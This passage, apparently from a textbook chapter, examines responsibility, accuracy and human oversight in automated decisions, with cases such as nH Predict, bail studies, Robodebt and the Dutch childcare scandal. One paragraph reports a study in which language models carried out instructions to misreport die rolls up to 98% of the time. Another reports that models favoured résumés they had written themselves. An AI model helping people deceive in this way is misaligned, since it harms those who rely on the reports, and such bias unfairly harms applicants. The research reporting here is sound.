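Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, treats people's control over a system as a matter of fact that varies between systems. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If it learns its own way of working and operates at a speed and scale beyond their control, the system itself may exercise power over people. Lazar says this wouldn't make it a moral agent, so people could be subject to a power that they cannot sensibly blame. A credit model is far from this, since the bank can quickly switch it off.

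### Denying the gap, filling it or welcoming it

In a 2021 paper, "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", Daniel Tigard rejects the argument. He thinks Matthias and his followers treat responsibility too rigidly. He sees it as a flexible set of practices, including blaming, asking for reasons and demanding better conduct, that people can adapt to new technology. This view works well for answerability, because a manager can owe an explanation for something she neither controlled nor foresaw, but less well for blame. Engineers can correct a model that has harmed someone, but the model won't regret the harm, and regret is part of what an injured person may want.

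Others accept that there may be a gap and propose filling it by law. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers, who, like makers of hazardous materials, might then have to pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. The same reasoning extends to the institution that deploys a system. The lender chose to use the model and profits from it, so it should bear the cost when the model harms people. Nobody would have to prove what any employee controlled or foresaw.

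Strict liability has the considerable merit of ensuring that someone pays, but the payments can become a running cost. Suppose wrongful refusals cost a lender 50,000 a year in compensation, and a better application process would cost 80,000. The lender would save money by changing nothing. The applicants would be compensated but still not know why the software had refused them.

Goetze considers legal liability a partial solution for a related reason, and wants computing professionals to take responsibility as well. Goetze argues that developers and deployers have a tie to their systems similar to that of parents to a child. Parents don't fully control what their child does, but other people expect them to apologise, explain and clean up. Developers and deployers should likewise make themselves available to explain a system's decisions, and replace the system if its decisions can't be explained.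 This reply deals most directly with answerability, but it relies on professional conscience, and an employer may stop an employee who wants to explain a decision.

John Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option involves doing something seriously regrettable, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare the doctor guilt and blame that do little good. Christine Susienka, who thinks someone ought to bear the moral weight of a life-changing decision, would see that relief as a loss.

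Danaher's argument applies to few ordinary automated decisions. Refusing a loan is rarely a tragic choice for the lender. Institutions may also be tempted to call a choice tragic when they created the shortage themselves or keep the money they save. Even in the ventilator case, only blame would disappear, and the hospital could still say who adopted the machine and how it ranks patients.

### Blame that lands on the operator

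In practice, people often find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied accidents in highly automated systems and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

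The description also fits a later accident, in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about civilian deaths caused by military teams of people and machines, draws lessons from Uber's self-driving car about soldiers who will work with autonomous systems.

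Elish's case studies can't show how often this happens, and some operators really are at fault (the Uber driver was there to watch the road). Still, the pattern is nearly the reverse of Matthias's worry. He feared that there would be no one to blame, while Elish found that people were blamed without having the control that would justify it. This is a reason to be wary when companies answer complaints about automation by adding a human reviewer, because a reviewer with no time and no authority is convenient to blame. Whether reviewers catch errors is a separate, empirical question.

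### Does delegating to a machine make people less honest?

Diffuse responsibility might also change how people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

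In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three datasets: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
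| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying explicitly. A person who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to face that she is lying, but a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how.

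The fall to 15% may partly reflect how the experimenters counted honesty. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the main findings held when the experimenters compared the reported die rolls instead. The researchers also had not expected the fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, since those people could not use vague instructions to obscure what they were asking for.

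In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for machine and human agents, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. About half of the human agents who received a request to cheat fully refused it, although they were paid to comply. When Köbis and colleagues gave such requests to four language models, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. The most effective of the six safeguards they tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the instructions. A general reminder about fairness was less effective. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

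*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found, however, that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group risks losing its money unless members contribute enough to a common fund. The design of the task clearly matters. Online experiments with stakes of a few cents are also a weak guide to how executives behave, but the dial does resemble the way companies instruct their systems. A manager seldom orders software to treat anyone badly. She sets a target for cost or profit, and the people who might have refused to carry it out are no longer part of the process.

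### The nH Predict case

A dispute over nursing care in the United States shows how these problems combine. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that replaces the government's Medicare coverage for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when members use less care. Many insurers hired a company called naviHealth to manage members' care after they left hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

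Its prediction tool, nH Predict, compares details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated what happened next, in a 2023 series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

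In 2019, Frances Walter, aged 85, entered a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An automated tool estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care there. A naviHealth medical director cited that number when he or she concluded that Walter no longer qualified for coverage, and two days later her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued its denial. Payment stopped on the 17th day, while her medical notes recorded severe pain and said she couldn't dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for over three weeks of treatment.

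Dolores Millam had her insurance with UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's own insurance arm. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The estimate was 15 days. A couple of days after the 15 days had passed, she received notice that payment had ended. Her daughter said she made 100 phone calls to find out why. She also lost two appeals. By the time a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full, the bill had reached almost $40,000. The law provided a remedy in both cases, but Millam's daughter never found anyone who would explain the decision.

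UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe three steps. First, the tool estimates the length of stay and the patient's likely needs. Then a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help plan the discharge and choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. The coordinator can approve more care but can't deny it, and refers any case she is unsure about to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

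STAT reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a single stay projected at 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

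The two accounts conflict over what the doctors relied on. Walter's file supports STAT's, although it is one case from 2019 and involved another insurer. The accounts are easier to reconcile on who signed the denials, because a doctor may have signed every one while the estimate influenced when a patient's case came up for review, and so when she risked losing payment.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. The rise is suggestive, but the report doesn't establish how much of it the algorithm caused. The figures also cover only refusals of admission, whereas Walter and Millam lost payment during a stay.

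### What the court has decided so far

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that it used nH Predict in place of doctors, threatened to dismiss staff who departed from it, and knew it was unreliable because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. According to The Hospitalist, the complaint also alleged that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and nobody would challenge the other 9,980. The reversal rate doesn't measure how many of those were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the two figures together suggest that an insurer could lose nearly every appeal at very little cost.

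In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim ruled on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss the case. He dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law governs how insurers make coverage decisions and overrides state law on the subject. The two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. The court could ask whether the company had kept to that, but not whether relying on the algorithm was reasonable, which is probably what most patients would want to know.

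According to the ruling, UnitedHealth at that point denied any use of nH Predict. A year later, its lawyers described how coordinators use the tool but still denied that it determines coverage. Nissenbaum described people using the computer as a scapegoat, but UnitedHealth does the reverse. Its defence depends on the computer not having made the decision, so it points to its doctors.

The patients have made the most progress on answerability. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also identify the people who developed the tool and the members of its internal AI review board, and disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors.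 It does not have to disclose the source code or data. UnitedHealth had objected to naming everyone involved in issuing the notices that end coverage because there were thousands of them, an example of what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands.

Nothing in this chain implies a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Executives chose the tool and could have stopped using it. Anyone who estimates a patient's stay from the records of similar patients can foresee that the estimate will be too short for many patients. If managers also set the targets that STAT describes, they had enough control and foresight to deserve blame. The patients have lacked evidence of who did what, and they began to get it only through a lawsuit.

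The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September, the magistrate judge allowed the change and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). By then, five of the eight named claims belonged to the estates of people who had died.

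## Do automated decisions turn out better or worse than human ones?

The strongest defence of automated decisions compares them with human ones. People make mistakes too, so the fair test is whether a machine makes fewer on the same task. The right Huq proposes, to a well-calibrated machine decision, depends on that comparison. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued for using statistical tables rather than doctors' intuitions to predict how patients would behave. Woods recounts in *Robophobia* that the tables repeatedly did better, that large reviews across many fields have since supported Meehl, and that doctors mostly went on trusting their own judgment. Woods thinks people demand near perfection from machines while tolerating enormous risks from one another.

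Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, trace resistance to algorithms to several causes, including a wish to stay in control and a harsher reaction to a machine's error than to a person's. In their view, refusing an algorithm that does better than people looks like a serious error, but refusing may be sensible when nobody knows which does better. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes furthest, arguing that the law should recognise a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever the technology outperforms people.

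All of this depends on knowing whether humans or automated systems perform better. That is fairly easy to find out for autopilots but much harder for decisions about people, because a refusal usually prevents us from learning whether it was right.

### The New York bail study

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York's law directed judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model to predict that risk from records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model rated as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

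But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man with a short record because of alarming courtroom behavior that wasn't in the model's data. If the model would release him, assuming that he would behave like other men with short records could make the model look better than it is.

The researchers got around this by using the fact that cases were assigned to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average. If lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 75, the model can be used to select the 10 riskiest of the 85 to jail as well. A judge actually released the remaining 75, so the records show whether each came back to court. The researchers could then compare their failures to return with those of the 75 released by strict judges. In comparisons of this kind,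 the model chose better than the strict judges had.

The method cannot test whether the model would have been right to release the 15 defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, because they stay in jail throughout. To simulate a policy in which the model ranked everybody, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. They also checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

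On those estimates, the city could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. These gains are large, but they come from a simulation, which didn't test how judges would work with the model or how defendants might adapt to it.

Later research on New York City found problems with both judges and algorithms. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported. Many of the other judges may have predicted reasonably well. Other economists found that a sophisticated algorithm would discriminate against Black defendants in the city even without being given their race.

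Bail decisions are also unusually well suited to automation. Courts handle very many similar cases, the outcome is known within months, and the law is fairly specific about what to predict. Few other consequential decisions have all three advantages.

### How predictable are people's lives?

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested prediction over a longer period. Researchers received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction and whether a parent had been laid off. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the other half.

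The organisers scored the 160 teams by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables an expert had picked did almost as well as the winners and beat many other entries.

Most outcomes in that survey were hard to predict, not just those six. In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*). The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income, with an R² of 0.53. But a regression on one variable usually came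 close to the complex procedure, which improved R² by a median of only 0.01.

A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, but predictions were still often wrong in a contest with far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could train models on government records of about 4 million people. The best of these models identified 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it picked had one. A fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees.

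Luck in conception and pregnancy explains part of the shortfall, but the researchers' simulations suggest that much of it has other causes. In a separate survey of about 1,400 people, a model that used only people's stated plans for children predicted better than most of the contest entries. An official may learn more about a person's future by asking one question than by consulting every government record.

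This evidence weakens the case for complicated models, which often add little to a formula short enough to print on a card. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a model with two variables was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. None of this shows that a caseworker would predict better, and Meehl's evidence suggests she might do worse.

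How much weak prediction matters depends on who bears the consequences of the errors. A lender can profit from a slightly informative score because its gains and losses average out over thousands of loans. But a family that child-protection officers investigate because of an equally weak score has no other cases to offset the harm if the score is wrong.

### From an accurate prediction to a good decision

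Wang and colleagues also argue that an accurate prediction may not justify the decision based on it. They criticize predictive optimization, their term for automating decisions by predicting outcomes, as with the lender's credit model. Such a model learns what happened under past practices, but the institution needs to know what will happen if it acts differently.

In one example, a hospital model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had relied on the prediction and given these patients less care, it would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

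Lending has the same problem in a milder form. Charging a risky applicant more interest makes her more likely to default, so the score helps cause the default it predicts. Knowing someone's risk also doesn't show whether a given response will help. If a college's model predicts that two students will drop out, extra tutoring might help the one who is failing her courses but not the one who is moving to another city.

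Kleinberg and several co-authors had earlier defended prediction with the example of an umbrella. Someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this. Bail comes fairly close, since a defendant in jail can't skip a court date. But even there, a model that ranks people for jail doesn't predict who would have turned up after a reminder.

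"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 articles, reports and web pages, identifies 47 possible uses of predictive optimization, and examines eight of the most consequential. It finds at least partial evidence of seven flaws in all eight, including targets that are poor proxies for what matters. One health tool, for instance, predicted the cost of patients' care when the aim was to find those who needed care most. The paper concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them.

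The argument proves less than that about the choice between people and machines, because a judge who sets bail by instinct doesn't know what her decision will cause either, and she may never find out. It does support testing the whole policy, including the action that follows the score, against the alternatives. Lobel could accept such a test. She and Wang's group differ mainly over what should happen when nobody has run it. Wang's group has the better case on that question, because the developer usually holds the data and the person being judged bears the harm.

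### Language models in hiring and in court

There is little evidence that automated hiring tools work. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that he knows of no vendor of machine-learning hiring tools that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Vendors commission audits for bias, but a tool that scored everyone at random could pass one. Journalists who tested Retorio, which scores applicants from video, got a much higher score for the same recording when they digitally added a bookshelf behind the speaker.

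Research on language models has produced better evidence, though for narrower tasks. In a field experiment reported in 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviews, the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The experiment is good evidence for using AI to conduct interviews, but it did not test AI hiring decisions, because human recruiters made the decision in every group.

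Xu, Li and Jiang found in 2025 that language models choosing between résumés favoured those they had written themselves over comparable ones written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge, and the model, decided a fictional appeal in a war crimes case, in which the experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. Attempts to prompt the model to judge more like them failed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models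 may behave differently, but a better model would not settle the old dispute over whether judges should apply the law strictly or show mercy.

### Robodebt

Laboratory comparisons leave out much of what goes wrong when governments automate. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, compared two records of income without using machine learning or making predictions. People on welfare reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. When the two differed, software sent people requests to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the old payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

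Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings while she claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year was 26,000 dollars, or an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The software would count 1,000 dollars of unreported earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate a debt, although she owed nothing.

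The software did this arithmetic as its designers intended. Officials had chosen to treat an average as proof, to drop checks that staff used to make, and to make recipients disprove the debt. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Ministers went ahead, and the government continued after tribunal members began ruling against such debts in 2017. By the time it conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

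Before automation, staff had sometimes made the same error by averaging incomes by hand. Automation multiplied the error as the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week in late 2016.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they contained errors or fraud. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applications with high scores went to an official, who didn't learn the reason for the score, and the model had no further role. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the software's part when they say on their website that a Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud.

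The officials then asked for documents and could stop the payments. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution lost the entire year's benefit, so an error of a few hundred euros could create a debt of tens of thousands. Officials also judged that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

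Officials harmed some families without using the model. In 2014, a fraud team cut off more than 200 of them because they used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the team suspected. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

Narayanan treats the scandal mainly as a failure of procedure, since parents faced accusations based on flawed data and had no real chance to appeal. That seems right, although the score also did harm by steering foreign parents towards an exceptionally harsh rule. With an unbiased score, that rule would still have ruined families, though different ones.

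### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it designed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate further. The city used 15 characteristics, leaving out nationality and gender, and picked a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the plan.

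Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it that November. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported these findings in 2025.

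The trial was small, so chance may explain some of the differences between groups. Dropping the model also didn't show that the caseworkers were fair. But Amsterdam did what Wang and colleagues ask of developers, and stopped when the results were poor. Robodebt's officials ran their scheme for years without comparable evidence that it worked.

### Refused by everyone at once

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly refuses 20% of them. There will be about 2,000 wrongful refusals whether people or a model make the decisions. If ten reviewers err independently, the chance that all ten refuse the same person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, and nearly everyone gets several offers. If all ten employers use one model that always gives the same answer about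 the same person, they all refuse the same 200 people, who get no offers.

Human reviewers do not decide independently of one another. They may share a prejudice against foreign names, for example, so some applicants face repeated refusals even without software. But human reviewers disagree at least some of the time, and using a shared model removes that disagreement.

In "The Algorithmic Leviathan", Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman explain when an arbitrary decision wrongs someone. A decision can be arbitrary because someone applies the rules inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the rule, even if it is applied consistently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* illustrates the second kind with a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Creel and Hellman hold that one arbitrary refusal by a private firm does not usually wrong the applicant.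 Arbitrariness becomes a moral concern when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, shut her out of a broad range of opportunities. So much then depends on the refusals that she is owed a justification, and there is no good reason to give her if the rule is arbitrary.

On this account, a driver without a licence has no complaint if all ten haulage firms turn him down, but an applicant clearly has one if ten firms refuse her because she sat in front of a bare wall. The loan applicants with new job contracts fall in between, because the model misjudges them on a reasonable basis and lacks only one useful fact. The textbook chapter is stricter, holding that even one arbitrary refusal of a job or loan shows a lack of respect, and that the chance to try elsewhere may do little to excuse it.

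The Dutch birth contest gives some idea of how often separate models make the same mistakes. The five best models based on government records all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The best of the five missed 36%. If each had missed 36% independently, all five would have missed the same person only about 0.6% of the time. These were prediction errors, so the 21% doesn't measure how many people would be refused something. But the teams had used quite different methods on the same records, which suggests that employers would gain little by buying from different vendors if the vendors' data were alike.

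Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness. If each of the ten employers also interviewed one in ten of the people its model rejected, chosen at random, someone the model always misjudged would have a 65% chance of at least one interview. The employers would waste some interviews. A welfare agency can't spread its errors this way, because the people it refuses have no other agency to try.

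## Does human review answer the objection?

A welfare agency could instead have an official check the software's refusals. Human review means that a person checks a system's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Lawmakers in many countries have chosen this remedy because it seems to combine the speed of software with human judgement.

Supporters of human review hope for different things from it. A reviewer might catch errors, for example by noticing that a loan applicant with a score of 15% has just signed a contract for a better job. She might also be answerable to the applicant, who could ask her for the reasons. And by giving the case her own attention, she might show the respect that Susienka thinks a machine cannot.

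An institution can correct errors, explain its decisions, or treat people with respect without doing the other two. A fraud analyst may quietly restore a wrongly blocked account without explaining anything to the customer. A hurried official may get every case right and still treat people with contempt. A second program with better data might catch more errors than either of them, but nobody would feel respected by it. Most research on human review concerns errors, so we can learn little from it about explanation or respect.

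### The Wisconsin bail trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go home on a signed promise to return or must deposit cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, mostly about criminal history, to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A further rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes a randomised trial, run by researchers from Harvard, in which commissioners saw the assessment in half of the hearings and were free to ignore it.

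Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, where they call the commissioners judges. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
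| Judge and formula disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judges' decisions moved a little towards the formula's recommendations when they could see them, but they did not simply follow them. Of the 335 people for whom the judges saw a recommendation of cash bail, they released 162 without requiring it.

As in the New York study, missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether the decisions improved. Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of a trial contains 1,000 people, of whom 800 would return to court if released without bail. Judges without the score release 600 of those 800, and judges with the score release 620, so the number of people who faced bail needlessly falls from 200 to 180. The researchers can measure this drop of 20 without knowing the figure of 800, because random assignment makes that figure about the same in both halves and court records show how many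 people were released and returned.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three risks. Even showing the assessment only in the kinds of case where it seemed to help would have cut the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point. An earlier analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the assessment made judges more lenient towards women regardless of their risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

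The formula alone would have done worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. Part of its harshness may come from its cut-off, which the county could move. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than the judges. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judges clearly did better than the formula only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. At lower ratios, the data didn't show clearly which did better.

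These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases and concern a simple points formula in one county. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York records was more sophisticated, and its choices seemed better than those of strict judges. But a better prediction helps a defendant only if the judge uses it well. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

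### When the reviewer is worse at the task

Bail hearings are only one setting. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, as most oversight rules require.

Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the spread of individual results. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. On tasks that involved choosing between set options, as a reviewer does, they did worse by 0.27.

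The result depended heavily on whether the human or the system was better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's, while people who are bad at it override the machine in the wrong places. Across all the experiments, when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (effect size 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (effect size 0.54).

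Review is awkward to defend as a way to catch errors, since institutions often automate a decision because they believe the software is more accurate than their staff. If they are right, letting a reviewer overrule the software may well make the results worse on average. Review can do a great deal of good when the software is less accurate than the staff, but then the institution has misjudged its own system.

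Those experiments mostly predate the spread of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

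In the 2026 analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. These are associations across very different experiments, so they don't show that adding an explanation would help a given reviewer. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

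Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. A reviewer might make a good model slightly less accurate overall and still stop the occasional absurd result that would ruin someone. Officials would have stopped many of the false debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme if they had asked employers for payslips. Few laboratory tasks include errors with comparable consequences, and a participant who sorts hotel reviews for an hour has less at stake than an official whose name is on a decision letter.

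### Oversight that people can't carry out

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that governments have adopted human oversight without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation, the least demanding of the three approaches he identified. Few of the policies cite any evidence that people can do what the policy requires.

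Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't oversee these systems effectively. They often defer to a system when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it lets officials and vendors defend systems the agency should never have bought by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. That person may then take the blame for the system's failures, as the operators in Elish's case studies did.

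The Wisconsin trial supports the first objection in an unexpected way. The judges' decisions were no better when they had the formula, even though they often disagreed with it and so weren't deferring to it too much. If oversight were measured by how often people overrule the machine, these judges would have scored well.

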